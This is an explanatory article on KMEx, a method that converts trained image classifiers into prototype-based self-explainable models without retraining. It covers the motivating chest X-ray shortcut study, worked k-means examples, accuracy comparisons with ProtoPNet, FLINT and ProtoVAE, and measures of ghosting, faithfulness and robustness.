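# Michael Kampffmeyer and colleagues on making trained image classifiers self-explainable without retraining

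## Why Kampffmeyer and colleagues wanted to convert trained models

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which have millions of internal weights, and nobody can tell the reasons for a decision by reading those weights. Researchers in explainable AI try to find those reasons. One of their methods, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), keeps most of an already trained classifier as it is and makes the final decision depend on a comparison with typical examples of each class. Srishti Gautam, Ahcene Boubekki, Marina Höhne and Michael Kampffmeyer introduced KMEx in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Gautam and Boubekki contributed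 equally. Kampffmeyer, a machine learning researcher at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, supervised Gautam's doctorate.

Kampffmeyer motivates this work with a pneumonia classifier that went wrong, the opening case in the slides for *From Post-hoc Explainability to Self-Explainable Models*, a talk for iMIMIC, a workshop on interpretability in medical imaging. Kampffmeyer probably gave the talk on 6 October 2024. The slides are undated but cite a paper from the computer vision conference ECCV 2024. The programme book of MICCAI (2024), the medical imaging conference that hosts the workshop, schedules that year's workshop for the afternoon of 6 October in Marrakesh but doesn't list its speakers.

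### The pneumonia classifier that learned to tell hospitals apart

Labelled medical images are scarce, so researchers often pool them from several hospitals. In *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects a classifier. They combined two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, taking 1,099 training images with pneumonia and 1,099 without from each.

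They then built eleven training sets with the same number of images in each class, varying only the mix of sources. In each set, x% of the pneumonia images came from H1 and the rest from H2, with the proportions reversed for images without pneumonia. They increased x from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. At x = 90, about 989 of the 1,099 pneumonia images came from H1 and about 989 of the 1,099 other images from H2, so a classifier that ignored the lungs and only identified the source would be right on 90% of the training images. At x = 50, the source carries no information about the disease.

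Three test sets separate the two things a classifier might have learned. The last column gives the score of a pure source detector trained on the x = 100 mix.

| Test set | Pneumonia images | Other images | Accuracy of a pure source detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-100H1 | all from H1 | all from H2 | 100% |
| Test-100H2 | all from H2 | all from H1 | 0% |
| Test-50-50 | half from each | half from each | 50% |

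The real classifiers came very close to this at the extremes. With all the pneumonia images from H2, accuracy was almost 100% on Test-100H2, near 0% on Test-100H1 and 50% on Test-50-50. The opposite mix reversed the first two results. Even a slight imbalance noticeably lowered accuracy on Test-50-50. Kampffmeyer summarizes the result on a slide as "Acts as hospital classifier".

The best score on Test-50-50, from the balanced training set, was only 63.89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pneumonia was hard to detect from so little data, which makes a model more likely to rely on any shortcut. The team repeated the experiment with an easier task, distinguishing X-rays with any abnormality from X-rays with none. Accuracy with balanced data rose to 73.01%. The shortcut was less severe, but it still appeared at every unbalanced mix.

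Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the validation images had the same mix of sources as the training images. The team used these validation images to choose the best version of each classifier. A developer who holds back part of a lopsided dataset for testing in the usual way sees an excellent score.

Heatmaps showed that the classifiers relied on text in the images from a 60–40 mix onwards. Many X-rays carry text, such as the orientation or a timestamp, and its style reveals the source. The three test sets had already exposed the reliance on the source, but the heatmaps also revealed a problem that the test sets were not designed to detect. Balancing the hospitals had removed one shortcut but left others in place. In the balanced setting, one of the patterns that counted as evidence against pneumonia was a chest tube, so the absence of a tube counted towards pneumonia.

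The heatmaps are themselves imperfect evidence. Gautam and colleagues checked them by giving random values to the half of the pixels with the lowest relevance. If those pixels did not matter, the network's internal match scores should barely change. The scores fell by about 10% and 13% on average in the two extreme models, but by 48% in the balanced one. Random noise can disturb a network for other reasons, but the maps seem to be a better guide to a crude shortcut than to whatever the balanced model was doing.

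### Post-hoc explanations and self-explainable models

An ordinary pneumonia classifier might be built on ResNet34, a widely used network with 34 layers. Nearly all of the network is the encoder, which turns an X-ray into a list of 512 numbers, the embedding. This list can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, where training tends to bring X-rays of the same class close together. The last layer is the final classifier. For each class, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", it multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the class with the larger total. A developer can inspect every step of this arithmetic, but nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 512 numbers, so inspecting it gives no reason that a doctor could check. The network is therefore a black-box model, even to a developer who has its weights and training data.

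A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on such a model afterwards. Kampffmeyer's slides name two of these procedures, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, so it works without access to the network's interior. LRP needs that access because it starts from the prediction and passes shares of the score back through the layers until every pixel has one. The resulting heatmap, called a relevance map, shows how much of the score is attributed to each pixel. In a self-explainable model, by contrast, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

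The self-explainable models discussed here explain their predictions with prototypes. A prototype is a point in the embedding space that stands for a typical group of images of one class or, in some models, a typical part of such images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented ProtoPNet, a network for recognising birds, in *This Looks Like That*, whose title became the slogan for this idea. In their example, the network compares patches of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow with stored prototypes, and finds a similarity of 3.954 to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to that of a Brewer's sparrow. A weighted sum of many such scores determines the species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, summarises the explanation in plain words: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the prototypical ones for that species.

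The researchers in the X-ray study also used a ProtoPNet, with a variant of LRP to draw the heatmaps. Their classifier was therefore self-explainable, but it still learned the shortcut of recognising hospitals. Its self-explainability did help them find the shortcut.

### The argument for conversion

Gautam and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need explanations that match what the model actually computes, which self-explainable models offer. They say existing self-explainable models need special architectures, several loss terms and resource-intensive training. They conclude that a method like KMEx, which reuses networks people have already trained, would let many more people have a self-explainable model.

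They rely on Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the creators of ProtoPNet, for the claim about safety-critical uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would equal the black box, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user cannot tell which cases those are.

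Even an explanation model that matches the original model's predictions can be wrong about how it works, because it can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation model that uses race could then imitate the predictions quite well, but it would give a judge a false account of how the software works.

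Rudin instead objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmap of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap of evidence that the same picture shows a transverse flute.

These objections apply more to some post-hoc methods than others. LRP uses the network's own weights and fits no second model, so the argument about stand-ins applies to it less directly than to LIME. The complaint about heatmaps applies in full. Still, showing location was enough to expose the reliance on text in the X-rays, because a pneumonia detector should not depend on a timestamp. Location would help much less with a classifier that uses the lungs but classifies them incorrectly.

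Post-hoc methods also have defenders. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) addresses the objection that such explanations only approximate a system's reasoning. It focuses on medicine, where Rudin's position matters most. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends the methods as legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge. One could accept that claim about research and still agree with Rudin about decisions on individual patients.

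Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. If they were, a hospital might reasonably prefer the black box. The evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of age and past offences. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can come without a loss of accuracy, and grants that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. Chen and colleagues report that one interpretable image model, ProtoPNet, has accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes.

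### What the earlier models cost to build

Gautam and colleagues compare KMEx with three earlier self-explainable models, and each of them shows where the effort goes.

ProtoPNet adds a layer of prototypes, ten per class in the bird experiments, between the encoder and a final linear layer. Its training has three stages. First, the encoder and prototypes are trained together with a loss that penalises wrong answers, pulls patches towards a prototype of their own class and pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. Each prototype is then moved to the nearest patch of a real training image of its class, so that a person can look at it. Finally, the last layer is trained.

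FLINT, described in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), jointly trains a predictor and an interpreter that learns a dictionary of attributes. Using all the loss terms from the start can give poor results, so FLINT trains with two of them for two passes through the data, adds a third for one pass, and then uses them all.

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) comes from the same group as KMEx. It is built on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, so its decoder can turn a prototype into a picture. It trains in one run, without ProtoPNet's stages, but it needs the decoder and extra loss terms, including one that keeps the prototypes from duplicating each other.

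None of the three can be applied directly to a classifier that a hospital already runs. Someone has to train a new model, with more settings to tune. Gautam and colleagues think this is why post-hoc methods, which work on any trained model without changing it, have had most of the attention. This is plausible, but the popularity of post-hoc methods does not show that people would switch if the extra training and tuning were unnecessary.

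KMEx keeps the trained encoder and replaces only the final classifier, with a rule that gives an image the class of its nearest prototype. In a way this follows Rudin's logical point, because the prototypes determine the prediction rather than approximate the old classifier. However, the encoder is still as hard to interpret as before. KMEx also needs access to the encoder, so it can't be used on Rudin's other kind of black box, the proprietary model whose owner keeps it secret.

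Kampffmeyer presents KMEx in the slides under the heading "Bridging post-hoc and self-explainable models" and closes with the phrase "Best of both worlds". The slides give three reasons for wanting self-explaining models: they are interpretable by design, their explanations are faithful to the computation, and they can "go beyond what the model is looking at", a goal that matches Rudin's complaint about heatmaps. Kampffmeyer had already lectured on such models in London, in *Self-Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), and at the Saudi university KAUST in April 2024, in *Towards Self-explainable Deep Learning Models*. The KAUST abstract calls the lack of transparency a significant barrier to using deep learning in safety-critical settings. *Artificial intelligence that explains how it thinks*, written by the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research for a webinar aimed at health workers, describes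 a more modest use, in which the model marks the area where it finds pneumonia, as a post-hoc heatmap also could, and a professional checks it.

The order of the papers in Gautam's doctoral thesis, *Towards Interpretable, Trustworthy and Reliable AI* (2024), shows how the group arrived at conversion. Gautam begins with a way to draw sharper heatmaps for ProtoPNet and applies it in the X-ray study. The thesis then introduces ProtoVAE, a new model that has to be trained from scratch. The fourth paper, still under review when the thesis appeared in March 2024, presents KMEx, and the fifth is about the fairness of large language models.

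### Three properties a self-explainable model should have

The ProtoVAE paper also supplied the standard by which the group judges such models, and the KMEx paper takes it over. It has three parts:

- **Transparency:** the step from concepts to prediction uses only concepts and operations that a person can interpret.
- **Diversity:** the prototypes capture information that does not overlap, in the embedding space and therefore in the images.
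- **Trustworthiness:** the model is faithful, meaning that its accuracy and its explanations match those of the corresponding black-box model. Its explanations are also robust, so that similar images get similar ones, and they reflect the features that really matter for the task.

"Faithful" means something different here than in Rudin's argument. Rudin asks whether an explanation matches the computation of the model it explains, while Gautam and colleagues ask whether the self-explainable model matches the black box. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and neither measures whether the black box was any good. A perfectly faithful conversion of the hospital detector would still detect hospitals, but its prototypes might reveal this flaw.

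## How KMEx converts a trained network

KMEx starts from a network that somebody has already trained, such as a ResNet34 that classifies chest X-rays. Gautam and colleagues convert it as follows:

1. Keep the encoder exactly as it is and discard the final classifier.
2. Run the labelled training images through the encoder and store their embeddings.
3. In each class separately, use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to place L prototypes among the embeddings.
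4. Give each new image the class of the prototype closest to its embedding.

For one class with embeddings z₁, …, zₙ, k-means searches for the prototypes p₁, …, p_L that minimise

Σᵢ minₗ ‖zᵢ − pₗ‖²

where ‖zᵢ − pₗ‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Each image contributes the squared distance to its nearest prototype, and the aim is a small total. The algorithm begins with L provisional prototypes and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each prototype to the average of its group and repeats both steps until nothing changes. A prototype is therefore the average of a group of images from one class.

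KMEx doesn't retrain the encoder, but the developer needs the network's weights to compute embeddings and labelled images to cluster. A subset of the images is enough when the dataset is very large. The developer must also choose L, the number of prototypes per class, which is the only setting KMEx adds. Gautam and colleagues used 20 for a collection of faces and five for their other main datasets, and they list the need to fix L in advance as a limitation. A hospital that bought a classifier without its training images could cluster its own labelled X-rays instead, but the prototypes would then represent the hospital's images rather than the training images.

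### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, so each embedding is a point on a plane. Class A has training images at (0,0), (0,2), (6,0) and (6,2), and class B has them at (3,5), (3,7), (9,5) and (9,7). With L = 2 prototypes per class, the best prototypes are (0,1) and (6,1) for A, and (3,6) and (9,6) for B.

K-means does not always find the best prototypes. With a poor starting point in class A, it can stop at (3,0) and (3,2), where the sum of squared distances is 36 instead of 4. The usual remedy is to run it from several starting points and keep the prototypes with the lowest sum.

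A new image maps to the point (5,2). KMEx turns its distance d from each prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant. The score falls as the distance grows, so the nearest prototype has the highest score.

| Prototype | Class | Squared distance from (5,2) | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,1) | A | 26 | 0.04 |
| (6,1) | A | 2 | 0.41 |
| (3,6) | B | 20 | 0.05 |
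| (9,6) | B | 32 | 0.03 |

KMEx assigns the image to class A, and the explanation is that the image resembles the group of A images around (6,1). KMEx makes no further use of the other three prototypes. This is simpler than ProtoPNet's weighted sum of many scores.

The example also shows why a class may need several prototypes. With L = 1, the prototype for A would be (3,1), which lies in the empty space between the two groups and is typical of neither.

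### From a prototype to a picture

A prototype is an average of embeddings, so usually no image corresponds to it exactly. Gautam and colleagues display the training image whose embedding is closest to it. They argue that this is a reasonable approximation because k-means is unlikely to put a prototype far from the data. In the example, however, the images at (6,0) and (6,2) are equally close to the prototype (6,1). A user may therefore be shown the image at (6,2), which is closer to the new image than the prototype that determined the new image's class.

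Using the displayed image itself as the prototype would remove the mismatch. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) tried this in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, a study of a very similar method called IDEAL. With one large encoder that they had not adapted to the task, accuracy fell from 96.48% to 95.62% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 82.18% to 78.75% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

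The displayed image shows what the new image resembles, but not which pixels account for the resemblance. For this local explanation, KMEx uses Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) developed for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that*. ProtoPNet makes its own heatmaps by stretching a coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the image. On a photograph of a horse with a watermark in the lower left corner, ProtoPNet's heatmap highlighted the corner without showing whether the network was responding to the grass or the text, while the PRP map highlighted the text.

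PRP is a form of LRP that starts from the match with one prototype instead of the score for a class:

1. Take the similarity score as the total relevance to distribute.
2. Divide it among the numbers in the embedding. Each number gets a share proportional to 1/(δ + ε), where δ is the squared difference between the image and the prototype in that number. The closest matches get the largest shares.
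3. Pass these shares back to the pixels as LRP does, in proportion to how much each unit contributed to the next layer.

If the new image in the example had been at (4,2), its nearest prototype would still be (6,1), with squared differences of 4 in the first number and 1 in the second. The first number would get 20% of the relevance and the second 80%. ProtoPNet first gives all the relevance to the best-matching patch, an extra step that is unnecessary in KMEx because it compares whole images.

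The team tested PRP with traffic signs. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training set, and the resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% without it. From ProtoPNet's heatmaps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to be responsible. Removing those two cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but accuracy rose to 88.8% after the team retrained the last layer. The other prototypes must therefore also have carried information about the square. In a second model, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square to some degree.

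For a KMEx model that recognises birds, the map of relevant pixels highlighted the head, beak and eyes, and also some of the sky. A backward pass produces such a map after the model has made its prediction. The model compares the image with prototypes as part of its decision, but the map is still a post-hoc explanation of that comparison.

### Why accuracy should survive

Gautam and colleagues expect a converted model to be about as accurate as the original if the encoder separates the classes well. Like the original final layer, KMEx separates classes with flat boundaries. With one prototype per class, it is also a linear classifier. The squared distance from an image's encoding z to a prototype p is ‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·p + ‖p‖², and the first term is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest prototype means choosing the largest value of 2z·p − ‖p‖². The class averages determine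 the weights of this classifier, so KMEx has to put the boundary between two classes halfway between their averages, even if ordinary training would have found a better place for it.

This restriction can cause errors even when the classes are separable. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with class A's images at 0, 0, 0 and 4 and class B's at 5, 5, 5 and 5. A boundary at 4.5 would classify every image correctly. With one prototype per class, A's prototype is at 1 and B's is at 5, so the boundary is at 3 and the image at 4 is misclassified as B. With two prototypes for A, at 0 and 4, the boundary moves to 4.5 and that image is classified correctly.

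KMEx's accuracy depends on how far images lie from their prototypes compared with the gaps between classes. Let r be the largest distance from any training image to the nearest prototype of its own class. If prototypes of different classes are more than 2r apart, KMEx classifies every training image correctly, because each image is within r of a prototype of its own class and more than r from every prototype of another class. In the failed example, r is 3 and the prototypes are only 4 apart. Adding prototypes usually reduces r, but it also gives people more of them to examine.

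Training on the task tends to produce such compact classes. Angelov and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that had been trained on general images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The original network scored 95.55%, compared with 94.91% using twelve k-means prototypes per class and 94.92% using twelve randomly chosen training images per class. When the images of a class lie close together, almost any of them will do as a prototype. The choice of prototypes mattered much more in the same test on VGG-16, an older network, with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The original network scored 75.08%, compared with 73.83% using k-means prototypes and only 53.83% using random images.

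### Measured accuracy

Gautam and colleagues converted ResNet34 classifiers for seven datasets and averaged the results over five runs. The datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), doodles (QuickDraw) and celebrity faces labelled male or female (CelebA).

| Dataset | Original ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | FLINT | ProtoVAE |
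| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.6% |
| QuickDraw | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.6% |

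Conversion lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, on CIFAR-10. ProtoPNet, another self-explainable model, is more accurate than KMEx by 2.0 points on SVHN and 1.2 on QuickDraw, and beats the original network on both. Training ProtoPNet changes the encoder and can improve it, while KMEx uses the original network's embedding as it is. But on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, KMEx is 3.8 points more accurate than ProtoPNet.

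These are mostly easy tasks with ten classes or fewer. In a preliminary test on 200 species of birds, accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%. The team also tried a version that clusters image patches, classifies each of the 49 patches in a new image and takes a majority vote. This could show more precisely which visual features the model uses, but accuracy dropped to 70.0%, and some of the prototypes were patches of background.

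The original and converted models can have similar accuracy but classify some images differently. On CIFAR-10, error rates of 14.4% and 14.7% could mean disagreement on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of images, depending on how much the errors overlap. A hospital that had tested its original classifier would need to test the converted one as well.

In one ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method, Gautam and colleagues replaced k-means with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a group in two. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 75.1% on MNIST, from 85.3% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 26.4% on QuickDraw. They suggest that the hierarchical splits put prototypes away from where the data concentrate. But the drop is hard to reconcile with their finding that accuracy barely changes with the number of prototypes, apparently even with one per class. If a single average represents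 a class well enough, the averages of its subgroups should not do so badly. The drop may have more to do with how the team ran this comparison than with any advantage of k-means.

### What the training times include

Across the seven datasets, ProtoPNet took between 4 and 16 times as long to run as KMEx, but FLINT took only 1.1 to 1.7 times as long. On MNIST, KMEx took 346 seconds, FLINT 429, ProtoPNet 3,597 and ProtoVAE 5,030, all on the same model of graphics card.

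KMEx's 346 seconds almost certainly include training the ResNet34. Gautam and colleagues describe the figures as full training times, and they list a learning rate and 10 to 30 passes through the data for KMEx, settings that k-means doesn't need. The comparison therefore applies to someone who doesn't yet have a classifier for the task, and who would save little time by choosing KMEx over FLINT.

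Someone who already has a trained classifier only needs to compute the embeddings and cluster them. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, Angelov and colleagues report 36,360 seconds for fine-tuning and another 208 for a conversion with 120 prototypes, less than 1% extra. KMEx is meant for people who already have trained networks, and it probably saves them much more time than its own reported run times suggest.

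### Was KMEx the first?

Gautam and colleagues call KMEx "the first approach for making any black-box model self-explainable", but the IDEAL preprint, which appeared in November 2023, weeks before theirs, contains essentially the same conversion. In one setting, Angelov and colleagues take a network fine-tuned on the task, cluster the embeddings of each class with k-means and give a new image the class of its nearest prototype. They say this turns a standard classifier into one that people can interpret through prototypes, with a small overhead.

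An even earlier related method is xDNN, introduced in 2020 by Angelov and Eduardo Soares. The later version of *IDEAL*, by Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, describes xDNN as a special case of its framework. xDNN also fine-tunes an encoder first, then selects prototypes and classifies each image by the most similar one, but Angelov and Soares presented it as a new kind of classifier, not as a way to convert existing ones.

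The broad claim to be first is therefore wrong. The KMEx paper does not cite IDEAL, and the two preprints appeared close together, so the groups probably worked independently. Unlike IDEAL, KMEx uses only a handful of prototypes per class, adds PRP maps and comes with a set of measures for comparing self-explainable models.

The two groups also had different aims. Angelov and colleagues were mainly interested in encoders that had learned from large general collections and had never been trained on the task at hand. In that setting there is no existing classifier to convert, and the prototypes create one. The version that Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2025) published in the journal *Neurocomputing* puts even more weight on this use. The CIFAR-10 results show the difference:

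| | KMEx | IDEAL with fine-tuning | IDEAL without fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Classifier trained on the task | Classifier trained on the task | General-purpose encoder |
| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | ResNet50 |
| Number of prototypes | 50 | 120 or 5,000 | 120 or 5,000 |
| Accuracy of the trained classifier | 85.6% | 95.55% | None to convert |
| Accuracy with k-means prototypes | 85.3% | 94.91% or 95.50% | 84.12% or 86.65% |

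Skipping the fine-tuning lowers the score by about nine points here, but it can help when the training data contain a shortcut. Angelov and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of birds and painted coloured squares on the training images of three of them, so that a network could learn the squares instead of the birds. They measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed birds and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A ResNet50 fine-tuned on these images scored 70.4, and converting it with k-means prototypes lowered the score to 67.2. An encoder without fine-tuning scored 76.7 with the same kind of prototypes.

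## How the quality of the explanations was measured

A converted model can keep its accuracy and still explain its decisions badly. Developers of earlier prototype models mostly judged the explanations by looking at them, and some also tested the heatmaps. Gautam and colleagues proposed numerical measures for the three properties in their standard (transparency, diversity and trustworthiness). They applied these measures to KMEx, ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE on the seven datasets from the accuracy comparison. They write that the purpose is to show the consequences of design choices, "not to rank models", because some users may need robust heatmaps more than varied prototypes.

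Kampffmeyer and colleagues nevertheless combine the results in a radar chart, where a larger area is better, and point out that FLINT has the smallest area. In practice, this ranks the methods. The ranking is unreliable because the area depends on the order and range of the axes, so the separate scores are more informative.

### Ghosting

Transparency requires that a user can trace a prediction back to the prototypes. Gautam and colleagues noticed that many prototypes in the earlier models are never the closest match for any training image, and they call this ghosting. With K classes and L prototypes per class, a model has KL prototypes. If U of them are the closest match for at least one training image, the ghosting score is

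1 − U/(KL)

A score of 0 means that no prototype is ghosted.

| Dataset | KMEx | ProtoPNet | FLINT | ProtoVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0 | 0.610 | 0.246 | 0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.580 | 0.251 | 0.012 |
| SVHN | 0 | 0.490 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.174 | 0 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.156 | 0.642 |
| QuickDraw | 0 | 0.156 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| CelebA | 0 | 0.695 | 0.220 | 0.335 |

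On MNIST, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes are ghosted, and on CelebA about 28 of 40 are. Someone studying every prototype to understand the model would spend more than half their time on ones that may have no data nearby.

A KMEx prototype can be ghosted only if every image in its group lies closer to a prototype of another class, in which case KMEx would misclassify the whole group. This is unlikely with five prototypes and hundreds or thousands of images per class, but it becomes more likely with more prototypes. On STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class, ghosting appeared as the team increased L.

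A ghosted prototype can still affect predictions in the other models. Gautam and colleagues describe ghosted prototypes as ones that a model never uses for prediction, but this is true only of models that decide by the single closest prototype, as KMEx does. ProtoPNet's final layer adds up the weighted scores of all prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) gives the weights at the start of training as 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose two prototypes of a class, both with a weight of 1, have similarities of 3.0 and 2.9 to an image. The second adds almost as much to the class's total as the first, yet it would count as ghosted if it came second for every image.

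*Tell me why* (2025) instead counts the prototypes with a non-zero weight in the final layer. By that count, all of ProtoPNet's ghosted prototypes could be in use. But a prototype with a negligible weight would also count, so neither number alone shows how much a prototype matters.

Gautam and colleagues suggest that geometrical constraints, such as ProtoVAE's requirement that the prototypes of a class point in different directions, protect against ghosting. The encoder may matter more, because ProtoVAE has substantial ghosting on exactly the three datasets where the team gave it a ResNet34 encoder. On the other four, they used the smaller encoders from the original ProtoVAE paper.

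The formula in the journal version is the one to use for computing the score. The formula in an earlier version of the paper adds up the number of images assigned to each prototype. Every image has one closest prototype, so that formula gives 0.98 for any model with 50 prototypes.

### Faithfulness to the original model

To measure how closely explanations match those of the black-box model, Gautam and colleagues computed LRP maps for the predicted probabilities of each self-explainable model and of the ordinary ResNet34. At each pixel they took the largest absolute relevance across the colour channels, then divided by the total so that each map sums to 1. If e(i) is pixel i's share in the self-explainable model's map and b(i) its share in the black-box model's map, the score is

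Σᵢ e(i) log(e(i)/b(i))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the two normalised maps are identical. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the black-box map gives each half the relevance. A model that splits the relevance 75–25 scores 0.13, and a model that puts it all on one pixel scores 0.69.

Averaged over 100 test images from MNIST, KMEx scored 0.130 and ProtoPNet 0.749. Across all seven datasets, the other three models scored roughly four to ten times as high as KMEx. Scores can only be compared within a dataset, probably because two maps can differ more when the images are larger. On CelebA, where the images have about 50,000 pixels instead of MNIST's 1,024, KMEx scored 0.717 and ProtoPNet 4.785.

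The order of the other models is less certain, because only KMEx's lead held up in both versions of the paper. In the earlier version, which used 1,000 images per dataset, ProtoPNet came second and ProtoVAE had the least faithful maps, though ProtoVAE's score on STL-10 was 0.361, close to KMEx's 0.354. In the journal version, ProtoVAE is closer to the black-box model than ProtoPNet and FLINT on every dataset, but its score on STL-10 is five times KMEx's.

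Taking absolute values hides one kind of disagreement between the models. If a pixel counts as evidence for a class in one model and equally strong evidence against it in the other, it has the same value in both normalised maps. A score of 0 therefore shows that both models rely on the same places to the same degree, though possibly in opposite ways.

The divergence also doesn't measure whether a map describes the model that produced it, which was Rudin's question. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, treat this as a separate property, which they call correctness. If LRP gave the same misleading maps for the black-box model and the converted one, the divergence would be 0.

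### Robustness

The group's standard asks for similar explanations of similar images, but the test that Gautam and colleagues chose measures something slightly different. They replaced the pixels of an image with white noise, starting with the least relevant, and recorded the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. If P(t) is that probability when a share t of the pixels is noise, the score is the area under the curve:

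∫₀¹ P(t) dt

If a relevance map orders the pixels well, the predicted probability should stay high until only the important pixels remain. For example, a probability that stays at 1 until 40% of the pixels are noise and then drops to 0.1 gives a score of 0.46. The team used PRP maps for the closest prototypes in the self-explainable models and LRP maps for the class probability in the ResNet34, again with 100 test images per dataset.

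| Dataset | Original ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | FLINT | ProtoVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.572 | 0.116 | 0.200 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.360 | 0.379 | 0.339 | 0.142 | 0.291 |
| SVHN | 0.318 | 0.317 | 0.388 | 0.098 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.332 |
| STL-10 | 0.466 | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| QuickDraw | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
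| CelebA | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.484 | 0.832 |

KMEx's score is within 0.02 of the original network's except on CelebA, where it is 0.055 lower. Gautam and colleagues expected that conversion would not make explanations more robust, because nothing in KMEx trains the model for robustness. KMEx has the highest score of the four self-explainable models on four datasets, but never by more than 0.04. ProtoPNet's lead on MNIST and ProtoVAE's leads on SVHN and CelebA are much larger.

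The score depends on both the quality of a network's maps and the network's tolerance to noise. The team therefore also plotted what happens when noise replaces the pixels in random order. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's curve lies below its random curve, so its maps order the pixels worse than chance.

FLINT's scores are probably a poor measure of how good its maps are. If a model assigned equal probability to every class, each would get 0.1 on the datasets with ten classes and 0.5 on CelebA, which has two. FLINT scores between 0.09 and 0.142 on the ten-class datasets and 0.484 on CelebA, and its curves are nearly flat. Its probabilities in this test must therefore have been close to chance even before any noise was added, although FLINT usually picks the right class.

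Schlinge and colleagues test robustness in a way that is closer to its original definition. They slightly change an image's brightness, contrast and colours, blur and compress it a little, and add some noise. They record how much each prototype's similarity to the image changes and whether its rank among the prototypes changes. They apply these tests to ProtoPNet and two other models, but not to KMEx.

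### Diversity

Few image datasets come with detailed descriptions of their images, which makes it hard to measure how varied a set of prototypes is. Gautam and colleagues therefore measure diversity in the embedding space. They use each model's own similarity function s to avoid imposing a single distance measure on every model.

Let p₁, …, p_M be all the prototypes of a model. For each prototype pᵢ, the softmax function turns its similarities to all the prototypes, including itself, into shares that add up to 1:

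qᵢⱼ = exp(s(pᵢ, pⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(s(pᵢ, pₘ))

The diversity score is the average entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

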